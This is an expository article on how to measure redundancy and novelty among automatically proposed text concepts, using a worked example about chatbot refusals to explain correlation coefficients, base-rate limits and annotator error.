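# Measuring redundancy and novelty among automatically proposed concepts

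## How concepts are proposed and annotated

A proposed concept is a short, automatically written description, in plain language, of a property that a text may have, such as "refuses the request" or "uses headings". Language models can produce hundreds of these descriptions when given texts to compare. Sparse autoencoders, a kind of neural network, can also supply them once a language model has put their internal features into words. Researchers use the concepts to describe collections of text too large to read, such as chatbot answers, speeches in Congress and restaurant reviews. Many of the concepts in a list repeat one another, and some restate what people in the field already knew. Redundancy is the overlap between a concept and others in the same list. Novelty is what a concept adds to a stated body of earlier knowledge. Measuring either one starts with knowing where the concepts come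 from and who decides which texts have them.

The usual alternative is to choose the categories beforehand. A researcher who wants to know why people prefer one chatbot answer to another might pick politeness, humour and length, and test each against the recorded choices. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, object that this limits the findings to what researchers thought to measure. Their method, WIMHF, found a concept that few people would have listed in advance. In the Community Alignment dataset, answers that emphasised sustainability and eco-friendly options had a win rate 34 points lower. Three quarters of the people who made those choices described themselves as centrist or left-leaning, so hostility to environmentalism is an unlikely reason. After reading examples, the team concluded that sustainability had little to do with what the users were asking.

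Most studies of language models that judge other models' answers test a short list of suspected biases, such as a preference for longer answers. In *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*, Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith (2026) set out to find biases nobody had suspected. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, list properties that distinguish one model's responses from another's. One of these properties, asking the user for more context or details, showed a difference of +45.6 between Grok-4 and GPT-5.

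The proposed concepts don't need to be unfamiliar. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* that a researcher may know what surprise is without knowing that it predicts clicks on a headline.

### The pipeline

The proposer is the language model or pipeline that produces the concepts. It works from a set of texts and usually a target, which is the outcome the concepts should help predict. The target might be which of two answers a person chose, which headline drew more clicks, or which party a speaker belonged to. The proposer outputs only a description, such as "refuses the request", which does not yet identify the texts that fit it.

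An annotator, sometimes a person but more often a cheap language model, reads each text alongside a concept's description and judges whether the text has the concept. The judgments are recorded as 1 or 0 in the annotation matrix, which has one row per text and one column per concept. The mean of a column is the concept's base rate, the share of texts that have it. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write the descriptions for their method, HypotheSAEs, and had the smaller GPT-4o-mini fill in the matrix. Their held-out set of congressional speeches had about 12,000 texts, so annotating it for 20 concepts would take about 240,000 judgments.

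When the data are pairs of responses, the annotator chooses among three labels instead of two. In WIMHF, it records +1 if the first response shows more of the concept, −1 if the second does, and 0 if neither does. The counterpart of the base rate is then the share of pairs to which the concept applies, which Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) call coverage in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*.

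Each column of the matrix depends on the annotator as well as the concept's description. Clifford and colleagues gave several language models the same written principles (concepts phrased as rules for choosing between two answers). When two different models both labelled a principle as applying to a pair, their labels for which answer it favoured matched 73% of the time, compared with 81% within a single model. Annotating one concept twice would therefore give two somewhat different columns.

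The last step relates the matrix to the target. The simplest calculation takes one concept at a time and subtracts the average target among texts without the concept from the average among texts with it. For "asks a question directly to the reader", in data on news headlines and clicks, Movva and colleagues found a difference of −0.12. A regression can take all the concepts together. For a yes/no target *y* and *H* concepts it has the form

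Pr(*y* = 1) = σ(α + β₁*z*₁ + … + β_H *z*_H),

where *z*₁ to *z*_H are a text's entries in the annotation matrix, σ is the function that turns any number into a probability, and each β measures a concept's association with the target while the others stay fixed. Researchers often add controls, the length of the answer being the standard one. The coefficients describe correlations. Nothing in the procedure establishes that a refusal caused anyone to vote against an answer.

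### Two families of proposer

The more direct kind of proposer is a language model that looks at examples and describes how they differ, which Xu, Liu and Ai (2026) call "sample-and-propose" in *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates*. A typical case is the method for preference data in *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024). For each pair of answers, a language model receives the pair and the recorded choice, and proposes principles that would explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output". A model can only take in a few examples at a time, so the proposals come from many separate calls, and Findeis and colleagues note that nearly identical principles may come up repeatedly. They therefore group the principles by similarity of wording and keep one at random from each group, before an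 annotator tests the remaining principles on the data. With too few groups, good principles may never reach the test, but with more groups, duplicates remain, so the procedure offers a second round of grouping at the end.

The other kind of proposer starts from numbers. An embedding model turns each text into a long list of numbers, 1,536 of them in HypotheSAEs, such that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The individual numbers are hard to interpret. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites the list as a few active features out of many. In outline it computes

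*z* = ReLU(TopK(*W*(*e* − *b*) + *c*)) and *ê* = *Vz* + *d*,

where *e* is the embedding, *z* holds the features, TopK sets all but the *k* largest entries to zero, ReLU sets any negative ones to zero, and *ê* is an attempt to rebuild the embedding from what remains. Training adjusts *W*, *V* and the offsets *b*, *c* and *d* until *ê* comes close to *e*. The idea behind the restriction is that a whole dataset may span a great many concepts while a single text contains only a handful, and in practice many of the resulting features do track one recognisable property. A feature is still only a number, though. To get a concept in words, HypotheSAEs shows a language model ten texts on which the feature is strongly active and ten on which it is weakly active, and asks what the first ten have that the others lack. The target plays no part in training the SAE. It comes in afterwards, when a regression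 with a penalty on the number of features selects those worth describing.

WIMHF (Movva et al.), for example, trained SAEs with 32 features on the difference between the embeddings of two competing answers, with about four features active per pair. GPT-5 looked at five pairs on which a feature had a large value and described how the answers differed. A smaller model then annotated 300 other pairs using only that description. The description's fidelity is the correlation between these annotations and the feature's actual values, and WIMHF dropped any feature whose fidelity was not statistically significant. On data from LMArena, a website where users vote between two anonymous chatbots, one of the remaining features was described as "refuses user's request". It occurred in 16% of the pairs and lowered an answer's predicted win rate by 31 points with length held constant.

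That last figure comes from the feature's values, not the annotator's judgments. Here the SAE filled in the column, and someone added the description later as a label, so how well the column predicts doesn't depend on how well the label fits. In *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, a survey of such methods, Feldhus and Kopf (2025) warn that a label's wording also depends heavily on the prompt and on the model that writes it.

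### When twenty concepts are fewer than twenty ideas

With either kind of proposer, a list of 20 concepts may contain far fewer distinct ideas. Wedgwood and colleagues obtained 18 features with reliable descriptions from their preference data. One reads "directly fulfills the user's potentially sensitive request instead of refusing to answer", and another is about fulfilling "inappropriate or harmful content requests instead of refusing on safety or ethical grounds". These look like the same idea in different words, but the judges treated them differently. On the first, Claude Sonnet 4.5 favoured compliance about four points less than humans did, while the other two models were closer to the human figure. On the second, Claude and GPT-5.1 were both about six points below humans. It is hard to tell from the wording whether this is one finding about refusals or two.

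Annotating a reworded concept costs as much as annotating the original, but only measures the same property again. Movva and colleagues estimated that running either of two rival methods, which annotate every training text, on 200,000 restaurant reviews would take 78 hours and cost more than $500 at early-2025 prices. Redundant concepts also take up places in a limited list. Movva and colleagues tested whether methods could recover five known topics from Wikipedia articles with a list of five concepts. BERTopic, a topic model, used more than one of its concepts on state highways and missed the topic of historical battles.

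Duplicate concepts distort the statistics in different ways depending on which regression the researcher runs. Suppose people dislike refusals and the list contains two phrasings of "refuses". A joint regression has to divide one effect between two nearly identical columns, and the data provide little basis for dividing it. Each coefficient comes out smaller or less certain than a single concept's would have been, and both may fail a significance test even though refusing matters. WIMHF instead fits a separate regression for each feature, with length as the only other variable. Both copies then show the full effect, and a reader of the table counts one finding twice.

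Scoring concepts one by one does not reveal redundancy. Clifford and colleagues observe that a principle can be accurate and still redundant. They assembled a set of 30 principles by adding one at a time, each time choosing the one that most improved the predictions of the whole set. This method tends to pass over a near-copy of a principle already in the set, because the two give wrong predictions in the same cases.

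### A running example

In this invented example, an annotator has judged 1,000 chatbot responses against five concepts. The counts are small enough to work out each measure by hand.

| Concept | Responses that have it | Base rate | Of these, also A | Of these, not A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: "refuses the request" | 200 | 20% | – | – |
| B: "declines to help" | 190 | 19% | 171 | 19 |
| C: "refuses to give medical advice" | 40 | 4% | 40 | 0 |
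| D: "complies in full" | 780 | 78% | 0 | 780 |
| E: "gives a short answer" | 220 | 22% | 180 | 40 |

Most readers would consider A and B the same concept, but the annotator marked 48 responses as having only one of them. Of these, 29 have A without B, and 19 have B without A. The annotator may have made errors, or refusing may differ slightly from declining to help.

C is a subset of A and covers a fifth of it. If A is already on the list, C adds only which refusals concern medicine. That might be worth knowing if people feel differently about medical refusals.

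D and A never occur together, and only 20 responses have neither, perhaps because those responses answer half of a question. D is therefore nearly the negation of A, and a list containing both gives almost no more information than a list containing only one.

E is the difficult case because brevity and refusal are different properties that often occur together. The data include 40 short answers that are not refusals and 20 long refusals, but 180 of the 200 refusals are short, so E shares more responses with A than B does.

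## What it means for two concepts to be the same

Most people would merge the two refusal concepts in the running example, A and B, but keep the short-answer concept E separate, so they must be judging sameness by something other than the number of shared responses. Calling two concepts "the same" may mean that their descriptions have the same meaning, that the concepts apply to the same texts in a dataset, or that they provide the same information for predicting a target.

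### Three senses of sameness

Two descriptions have the same meaning if someone who understands both can tell, without looking at any texts, that whatever fits one must fit the other. "Refuses the request" and "turns the request down" pass this test. Agreement on a dataset can't prove that two descriptions have the same meaning, because they must agree on every text that anyone could write, but one clear counterexample can show that they don't.

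Two concepts have the same extension on a dataset if they apply to exactly the same texts in it. If *D* is the dataset and *c*(*x*) is 1 when concept *c* applies to text *x* and 0 when it doesn't, the condition is

*c*₁(*x*) = *c*₂(*x*) for every *x* in *D*.

Whether two concepts are the same can depend on *D*. It also depends on which texts actually have each concept, but annotators make errors that would give even perfect paraphrases different labels. In practice, researchers therefore measure how much the two columns of labels overlap.

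Two concepts have the same predictive role for a target if each improves predictions of it, but adding either one to a model that already contains the other does not improve them further. Two concepts can have equal effects without having the same role. If headings and politeness each raised an answer's win rate by ten points, a model would still predict better with both, because many answers have only one of them. Each concept must improve predictions because otherwise any two useless concepts would count as the same.

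Taken literally, this condition is very strict. With no other concepts in the model, two yes/no concepts meet it only if their columns are identical or exact opposites. Anyone who uses it has to decide which improvements are too small to matter.

Concepts with the same meaning have the same extension on every dataset, and concepts with the same extension have the same predictive role for any target, but the reverse is not true in either case.

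Predictive role also changes most easily. For WIMHF, Movva and colleagues used one language model to annotate five preference datasets with the same descriptions. Flippant jokes raised an answer's predicted win rate on Reddit and LMArena but lowered it on HH-RLHF, a set of comparisons between assistant answers.

The other variables in the model matter too. Xu and colleagues cite an older finding that talk of national parks predicts a politician's party. It does so because some states have far more public land than others, so the concept may predict little once the model includes the speaker's state. They also built a test set from summaries of congressional bills in which ten subtopics distinguished two groups of bills, but in opposite directions before and after 2011. Over the whole period the differences can cancel, which would make all ten concepts look equally useless.

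### Hearts, kidneys and short refusals

The standard example of two terms with the same extension but different meanings comes from W. V. O. Quine's *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* (1951), which compares "creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney". The terms may apply to exactly the same animals, but they differ in meaning, because someone who understands both would still need anatomy to find that out.

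Quine argued that nobody had drawn a clear boundary between statements that are true because of what their words mean and statements that are true because of facts about the world. If he was right, "same meaning" is the hardest sense of sameness to make precise, and judges who agree about one pair of concepts may have no rule for settling a disagreement about another. He also conceded that, for most purposes, agreement in extension is as close to synonymy as anyone needs.

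That concession is safe only as long as the relevant facts do not change. Quine also gave the example of "9" and "the number of planets", which named the same number until astronomers reclassified Pluto in 2006.

A and E coincide in the same accidental way, because this chatbot happens to keep its refusals short. In the running example, 60 responses have only one of the two, compared with 48 for A and B. Suppose a second dataset contains 1,000 responses from a chatbot that explains its refusals at length. It has the same base rates, 200 refusals and 220 short answers, but only 30 responses are both. Then 170 refusals are long and 190 short answers are not refusals, so 360 responses have only one of the two. A and B should still apply to mostly the same responses, because a long refusal still declines to help.

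Quine similarly noticed that two definitions can be interchangeable in the contexts somebody cares about but differ elsewhere. A researcher who will only describe the first chatbot loses fairly little by merging A and E. But if the researcher concludes that people dislike short answers and applies this to the second chatbot, the conclusion may be wrong for those 190 helpful short answers.

A few texts written for the purpose can often show that two concepts differ in meaning, without a new dataset. For A and E, one long refusal and one short, helpful answer are enough. Agreement is weaker evidence that two concepts are the same, because concepts that agree on several datasets may still differ on a kind of text that none of those datasets contains.

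### Paraphrases, subtypes and opposites

Asking only whether two concepts are the same gives "yes" for A and B and probably "no" for A paired with C, D or E, even though A relates to each of those three in quite different ways.

A and B are paraphrases, or close to it. 86% of the responses with A have B, and 90% of those with B have A. Every response with C, "refuses to give medical advice", also has A, but not the reverse. This is subsumption, and here it follows from the meanings, since a medical refusal is a kind of refusal. Subsumption can also be an accident of the dataset, as it would be if every short answer happened to be a refusal.

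Real lists of proposed concepts contain both paraphrases and subtypes. Movva and colleagues trained WIMHF's autoencoder twice on HH-RLHF, with different random seeds, and matched each concept to the most similar description from the other run. One match paired "refuses to provide insulting or harmful content" with "refuses to provide harmful, offensive, or policy-violating content", a near-paraphrase. Another paired "does not provide concrete, actionable guidance for committing wrongdoing" with "refuses to provide advice for committing violence or murder", which is narrower. Both pairs are reasonable evidence that the method finds similar concepts each time, which the test was meant to check, but weaker evidence that the two runs found the same concepts.

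A and D, "complies in full", are nearly opposites. Their extensions are almost as different as possible, but anyone who knows that a response complies in full also knows that it does not refuse. D can therefore replace A in a regression almost equally well, with the sign of the coefficient reversed.

Opposites become exact in some pairwise data, where the annotator compares two responses and records +1, −1 or 0. Whenever the first response is more concise, the second is more verbose. Each +1 for "more concise" is then a −1 for "more verbose", and the zeros stay where they are, so

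*z*(more verbose) = −*z*(more concise)

for every pair. A list with both descriptions has one axis written down twice. If the coefficient for one is β, the coefficient for the other in its own regression is −β.

This works because both descriptions are comparisons along a single scale. Refusing and complying in full fit the pattern less well. If the first response refuses and the second answers half the question, the annotator should record +1 for refusing but 0 for complying in full, because neither response complies in full.

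Autoencoders can produce this kind of duplicate by themselves. Movva and colleagues found that an SAE with the usual ReLU learned redundant pairs of features on preference data, with one feature detecting a concept in the first response and the other detecting the same concept in the second. They removed the ReLU so that a single feature could take positive or negative values.

### Redundancy given a set

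All the relations so far hold between two concepts. Now add F, "refuses in a short answer". Anyone who has the columns for A and E can fill in F without reading a single response, because

*F*(*x*) = *A*(*x*) × *E*(*x*).

Neither column is enough alone. In the second dataset, only 15% of refusals are short and only 14% of short answers are refusals. Someone who compared F separately with A and E would conclude that F was distinct from both, but F adds no information to a list that already contains A and E.

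Pairwise redundancy is the overlap between two concepts. Redundancy given a set is the extent to which the other concepts together determine the one in question. In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) define non-redundancy as having one feature per concept and treat it as a property of pairs of features. A check that compares only pairs would not flag F as redundant.

A concept can be derivable from a set of concepts and still improve a regression on that set. The usual regression adds the effects of refusing and of being short. If people dislike short refusals more than that sum implies, F will improve the predictions, even though it is derivable from A and E. G, "neither refuses nor complies in full", applies to 20 responses in the first dataset. Its column is 1 − *A*(*x*) − *D*(*x*), which is linear in A and D, so adding it to a regression that already includes them doesn't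 improve the predictions.

A concept's redundancy given a set depends on which other concepts are in the set. Movva and colleagues took ten concepts from WIMHF and ten from Inverse Constitutional AI on each of five datasets. When they ran separate regressions for each method, 43 of WIMHF's 50 concepts and 28 of Inverse Constitutional AI's 50 were statistically significant. When they put both methods' concepts in the same regression, the counts fell to 34 and 21. Some of the lost concepts presumably repeated something on the other method's list, though a result near the threshold can also lose significance for other reasons.

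### Novelty needs a reference body

Novelty, unlike redundancy, depends on something outside the list, so a claim that a concept is new is incomplete unless the researcher specifies what it is compared with. That could be a set of known covariates such as length, the findings of particular studies, or everything published before a certain date.

A list can do well on novelty and badly on redundancy, or the other way round. If a proposer describes one undiscovered bias in two ways, both descriptions are novel relative to the literature, but one is redundant. A list of twenty famous biases might contain no duplicates and nothing new.

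It also matters whether the earlier knowledge was of the concept or of a finding about it. In Peng and colleagues' example of surprise and headline clicks, the finding could be new even though the concept is old.

Whether a concept is new also depends on the date of the archive it is compared with. *ShadowMiner v1* (2026) describes a system that proposes research hypotheses, each of which a panel of judges labelled "new" or "exists". A later check found about 34% of those labelled "new" in papers published after a freeze date. These hypotheses may well have been new on the freeze date, but they would not be new relative to an archive that included the later papers.

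Even with a fixed reference body, a more specific version of an old finding is hard to classify as new or redundant. An earlier study of the headline data found that emotionally intense words increase engagement. HypotheSAEs found that references to being surprised, shocked or unprepared increase engagement. Movva and colleagues count this as an advance because it is more precise, but a stricter reader could call it a special case of the earlier finding.

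### When a subtype counts as a repeat

Whether two concepts are the same also matters when both are in one list. *Retrieval is Enough* (2026), a paper on an agent that searches text collections for concepts, instructs a judge to mark a concept as redundant if it overlaps heavily with an earlier one. The examples include near-synonyms, such as "Fisheries" and "Fishing", but also "Tax incentives" and "Tax law", where one is part of the other.

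Suppose people choose 20% of refusals, whether medical or not, and 60% of all other responses. In the running example, medical refusals then win 20% of the time, compared with about 53% for everything else. Taken alone, C seems to lower an answer's win rate by 33 points, but the whole effect comes from refusing. A proposer could also list legal refusals, financial refusals and so on, and each would look like another discovery.

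Now suppose refusals still win 20% of the time overall, but medical refusals win 50% and the rest only 12.5%. Someone who dropped C would miss that people object much less when a chatbot declines to give medical advice.

In the LMArena data, answers that avoided sexual descriptions had a win rate 14 points lower, which could easily have been the same effect as the dislike of refusals. But the effect persisted when Movva and colleagues held the refusal feature constant, and it didn't change when they removed every pair containing an explicit refusal (8.8% of the data).

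In other cases the broad concept is useless and only the subtypes are informative. In one design in the bill summaries that Xu and colleagues used, one group's health bills might be about mental health and the other's about the drug industry. When health bills are equally common in both groups, "is about health" does not separate the groups.

A broad concept can also predict well and still be uninformative. On restaurant reviews, a rival method, HypoGeniC, explained slightly more of the variation in star ratings than HypotheSAEs did (an *R*² of 0.78 against 0.76). But one of HypoGeniC's most predictive concepts was disappointment with the overall dining experience, which, as Movva and colleagues point out, more or less restates the rating. HypotheSAEs proposed the narrower concepts of food poisoning, rude staff and dishonest business practices. Most reviews that mention these probably also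 express disappointment, so a strict rule against subtypes could delete the concepts a restaurant owner would find most useful.

The three senses of sameness don't determine which subtypes to keep. Zhang and Wang's rule of one feature per concept does so only after someone has chosen how finely to divide the concepts, and that choice depends on what the list is for. Someone counting a proposer's separate ideas can reasonably treat C as a repeat of A. A company deciding whether its chatbot should answer medical questions needs C and may have little use for A.

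## Correlation of annotations over a dataset

Shared extension is the only one of the three senses of sameness that a researcher can compute directly from the annotation matrix. Concepts that apply to the same texts have matching columns, and a correlation coefficient measures how closely two columns match. The calculation takes seconds once the annotations exist, but the result is harder to interpret because base rates, annotator errors and the choice of dataset all affect the coefficient, sometimes in opposite directions.

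### From two columns to one number

The procedure has four steps.

1. Take a sample of texts that the proposer did not see, and have the annotator judge every concept on every text. The prompt that Movva and colleagues used for HypotheSAEs contains one concept and one text at a time, which keeps the model's answer about one concept from influencing its answer about the next.
2. Remove any column that contains only 0s or only 1s, since it has no correlation with anything.
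3. For each pair of columns, count the texts with both concepts (*a*), with only the first (*b*), with only the second (*c*) and with neither (*d*).
4. Turn the four counts into a coefficient and sort the pairs by its size, ignoring the sign so that opposites also come to the top.

The usual coefficient is phi:

φ = (*ad* − *bc*) / √((*a* + *b*)(*c* + *d*)(*a* + *c*)(*b* + *d*)).

*Effect Sizes for 2×2 Contingency Tables* (Olivier and Bell, 2013) shows that the phi coefficient is the Pearson correlation of two yes/no variables. For pairs of responses, where the entries are +1, −1 and 0, the ordinary Pearson formula gives the correlation.

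Two other common measures leave out the texts that have neither concept:

Jaccard overlap = *a* / (*a* + *b* + *c*) and F1 = 2*a* / (2*a* + *b* + *c*).

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Here precision is the share of texts with the first concept that also have the second, and recall is the share of texts with the second that also have the first. Jaccard overlap equals F1 / (2 − F1), so the two measures rank pairs identically and a researcher needs only one of them.

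For "refuses the request" (A) and "declines to help" (B) in the running example,

φ = (171 × 781 − 29 × 19) / √(200 × 800 × 190 × 810) = 133,000 / 156,920 = 0.85.

The other pairs work the same way.

| Pair | Both | Only A | Only the other | Neither | Phi | Jaccard | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B, "declines to help" | 171 | 29 | 19 | 781 | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| A and E, "gives a short answer" | 180 | 20 | 40 | 760 | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.86 |
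| A and C, "refuses to give medical advice" | 40 | 160 | 0 | 800 | 0.41 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| A and D, "complies in full" | 0 | 200 | 780 | 20 | −0.94 | 0 | 0 |

Researchers have long disagreed about whether to count joint absences. Brusco, Cradit and Steinley (2021), in *A comparison of 71 binary similarity coefficients*, trace the case for leaving them out to ecology and biology, where a shared presence is more informative than a shared absence. The same reasoning seems sensible for concepts, most of which are absent from most texts. But Jaccard and F1 can't identify opposites, because they are 0 for A and D, just as they would be for two rare concepts that happened never to apply to the same text. They are also high for common concepts, even unrelated ones. Two unrelated concepts that each apply to 80% of texts will both apply to 64% of them by chance, which gives a Jaccard overlap of 0.67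 and an F1 of 0.80, while phi is 0.

Brusco and colleagues also simulated columns at 15 combinations of base rates and sorted the coefficients into two groups by how closely they tracked one another. The grouping at base rates of 10% had an agreement score of only 0.05 with the grouping at 50%, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Two coefficients that are interchangeable on one dataset may therefore diverge on another, and there is little reason to borrow a cut-off from a field with different base rates.

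### A paraphrase and a coincidence

Phi is 0.85 for A and B, which most readers would call paraphrases, and 0.82 for A and E, which coincide only because this chatbot keeps its refusals short. Nobody would have a reason to put a cut-off between those two numbers without already knowing which pair was the paraphrase. A fresh sample could even reverse their order, since the annotations of A and B differ on 48 responses and those of A and E on 60, and each count varies by chance by about seven from one sample of 1,000 to the next.

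More data from this chatbot would settle the order but not whether the concepts are the same idea, since even a million responses would still contain mostly short refusals. Data from a different chatbot is more informative. For the second chatbot, which explains its refusals at length, the overlap of A and E falls from 180 responses to 30, and phi falls from 0.82 to −0.08. The overlap and phi for A and B should stay about the same. A high phi is therefore good evidence that two concepts are interchangeable in one dataset, but fairly weak evidence that they are the same idea.

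### The ceiling that base rates impose

Phi can reach 1 only when the two base rates are equal. To see why, write *p*₁ for the smaller base rate, *p*₂ for the larger and *p*₁₂ for the share of texts with both concepts. In these terms

φ = (*p*₁₂ − *p*₁*p*₂) / √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

Once the base rates are fixed, only *p*₁₂ can vary, and the overlap can't be larger than the smaller concept. Replacing *p*₁₂ with its maximum, *p*₁, and simplifying gives

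φ_max = √( *p*₁(1 − *p*₂) / (*p*₂(1 − *p*₁)) ).

A and C have base rates of 20% and 4%, so their phi can be at most √(0.04 × 0.80 / (0.20 × 0.96)) = 0.41. Their phi reaches this maximum because every medical refusal is a refusal. Someone scanning a list of correlations would probably take 0.41 for a moderate resemblance, even though the two concepts overlap as much as their sizes permit.

The limit can be much lower than that. Olivier and Bell reanalysed a study of cars overtaking a cyclist, in which the rider wore a helmet in 48.8% of cases and the driver passed unsafely close in 4.7%. With those proportions phi could not have exceeded 0.23, however strongly helmets affected drivers.

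Olivier and Bell consider this a serious defect and prefer the odds ratio, *ad* / *bc*, which has no ceiling. The ceiling matters less for measuring redundancy. The odds ratio of A and C is infinite because *c* is 0, but it would also be infinite for two identical columns, so it can't distinguish a subtype from a duplicate. Dividing phi by its ceiling has the same drawback, since the result is 1 in both cases. Reading phi alongside its ceiling is more informative. A low phi that equals its ceiling suggests a subtype, and a high phi means that the extensions nearly coincide. Dividing by the ceiling doesn't help with the harder comparison, where it changes 0.85 and 0.82 to 0.875 and 0.872.

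There is also a floor. If the two base rates add up to less than 1, phi can't go below

−√( *p*₁*p*₂ / ((1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)) ).

The correlation between A and D is −0.94, the lowest value their base rates allow. For two concepts with base rates of 4% each, the lowest possible correlation is −0.04, so medical refusals and legal refusals that never occurred together would look much like a pair of unrelated concepts.

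### Attenuation by annotator error

Suppose a list contains the same concept twice, and the annotator makes some random mistakes each time. The columns will disagree wherever it erred on one and not on the other, so their correlation will be below 1. The psychologist Charles Spearman worked out by how much in 1904. Saccenti, Hendriks and Smilde (2020), in *Corruption of the Pearson correlation coefficient by measurement error*, restate his result in terms of the ratio of error variance to true variance. Written with reliabilities, the share of each column's variance that reflects the concept, it becomes

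observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability₁ × reliability₂).

If both reliabilities are 0.85, two identical concepts correlate at about 0.85. A researcher who expected duplicates to correlate near 1 and set the cut-off at 0.9 would miss them all. Saccenti and colleagues describe a similar problem in biology, where researchers often treat two molecules as linked if their concentrations correlate above 0.6. In their simulation, error variance of around 15% of the biological variance was enough to lower the correlation between two genuinely linked molecules below 0.6.

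Spearman's formula assumes that the errors in one column are unrelated to the other column's errors and true values. Under that assumption, it holds for yes/no labels as well as continuous measurements.

An annotator's reliability depends on how common the concept is. If an annotator finds 90% of the texts with a concept and wrongly marks 2% of the rest, its reliability is 0.79 when the concept's true base rate is 20%. At a true base rate of 4%, its reliability falls to 0.57, because about a third of the texts it marks are false positives. Two wordings of the rarer concept would then correlate at only 0.57 even though they mean the same thing.

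Correcting for attenuation means dividing by the same factor:

estimated true correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability₁ × reliability₂).

If every concept has a reliability of 0.85, the correction raises the correlation between A and B from 0.85 to 1.00, which fits the idea that they are one concept with noisy labels. But it also raises the correlation between A and E from 0.82 to 0.97. The correction separates the two pairs only if the reliabilities differ. Length is probably easier to judge than refusal, so E may be more reliable. If its reliability were 0.95, the corrected correlation between A and E would be 0.91. Estimating each concept's reliability therefore matters more than having a good average.

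The corrected correlation can exceed 1. If B's reliability were 0.80 and A's 0.85, the estimate for A and B would be 1.03. Saccenti and colleagues attribute such values to sampling error, which is larger for a corrected coefficient than for an uncorrected one of the same size. An estimate of 1.03 is best read as meaning that the data are compatible with a perfect correlation.

### Estimating reliability by annotating twice

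The attenuation formula can also be used to estimate reliability, by annotating one concept twice on the same texts and correlating the two sets of annotations. The true correlation is 1, so if the two runs make independent errors at the same rate, the observed correlation equals the reliability.

Studies of annotators more often report kappa, which is the agreement beyond chance divided by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. Cohen's kappa equals phi when the two columns have equal base rates. Raw agreement is a poor substitute because it can be high by chance when a label is rare. In *Same question, different history* (2026), two language models from different developers labelled 62,096 responses and agreed on 97% of them, but the label applied to only about 5% of responses and kappa was 0.60.

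The most useful recent evidence is *A Repeated-Measurement Study for Cultural Analytics of English Song Lyrics* (Smith, Ho and Laux, 2026), in which five language models judged four yes/no properties of a song's narrator, with three runs per model. For GPT-4o-mini, the annotator in HypotheSAEs, kappa across runs was 0.80 for high self-esteem, 0.72 for self-control, 0.58 for seeking to belong and 0.47 for seeking recognition. The team ran the models between March and May 2025, but lost some files and had to regenerate most of GPT-4o-mini's third run in 2026. The spread is still large for one model and one prompt. At a reliability of 0.47, two wordings of "seeks recognition" would be expected to correlate at 0.47, well below many pairs of concepts that merely tend to occur together.

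The way annotation is repeated matters, because a model run twice on the same prompt may repeat its mistakes. In *Labels Generated by Large Language Models Help Measure People's Empathy in Vitro* (2025), one model labelled 1,000 texts twice, and its two sets of labels agreed at 0.99 on a scale similar to kappa, while agreement between two different models was 0.80. Someone who took 0.99 as the reliability would conclude that no correction was needed. Smith and colleagues found the same pattern in the lyrics, where agreement across the five models was about 0.61 for self-esteem and 0.42 for recognition.

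Rewording the prompt is an easier test than switching models. *What Is Actually Being Annotated?* (Liu, 2026) compared labels from differently worded prompts with the same meaning. The labels varied substantially on an interpretive task and were more stable on one that relied on factual knowledge. Taking a majority vote across the prompts made the labels more reproducible. For concepts such as "refuses the request", where the difficult cases depend on how one reads the phrase, rewording probably gives a more realistic estimate of how reproducible the labels are than running one prompt twice.

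### Errors that two columns share

Annotator errors can raise correlations as well as lower them when one model fills in the whole matrix. The annotation prompt for HypotheSAEs includes the instruction "When uncertain, output No." If a response is garbled, or in a language the model reads badly, the model will tend to put a 0 in every column of that row regardless of what the response contains, which makes unrelated concepts agree on that row.

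Saccenti and colleagues derive the effect for errors that are partly shared. Let *s* be the variance of the shared error and *u* the variance of the unshared error, each as a fraction of the true variance and the same for both columns. Then

observed correlation = (true correlation + *s*) / (1 + *u* + *s*).

With *s* = 0.2 and *u* = 0.1, two unrelated concepts have a measured correlation of 0.15, a true correlation of 0.5 rises to 0.54, and one of 0.9 falls to 0.85. In general, true correlations below *s* / (*s* + *u*), here 0.67, rise and those above it fall. Shared error therefore makes distinct concepts look more alike, while duplicates still correlate below 1.

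The ordinary correction makes this worse. An error that comes from the text will probably recur when the same model rereads the text, so the error looks like reliable signal when annotation is repeated. In the example, two runs of one concept would correlate at 0.92. Dividing 0.54 by 0.92 gives 0.58, which is further from the true 0.5 than the uncorrected 0.54.

Few studies directly measure shared error across two concepts, but there is plenty of evidence that language models' errors are systematic. In *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026), a model made fifty judgements on a five-level scale and never used two of the levels, while one human annotator used four levels and the other used all five. Replacing the model with a second human raised kappa from 0.42 to 0.54. In the lyrics study, all five models used the same combination of labels most often, which Smith and colleagues read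 as a sign of shared as well as individual bias.

One remedy is to annotate A with one model and B with another, so that no single model's habits affect both columns, but this helps only to the extent that the models err differently. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, against the 33% expected if they had picked among the wrong options at random. Models from the same company agreed more, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Linguistic Annotation* (2026) also found that models from the same family mostly cluster together in how they label Old English texts.

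Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions, a task closer than exam questions to judging whether a response refuses. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the deviations from human ratings correlated at about 0.65. Some of that correlation may come from peculiarities of the human ratings, which the researchers acknowledge are subjective, but two models are still probably not independent annotators.

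Majority voting has the same problem, because it removes errors that vary between models or prompts but not errors they share. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

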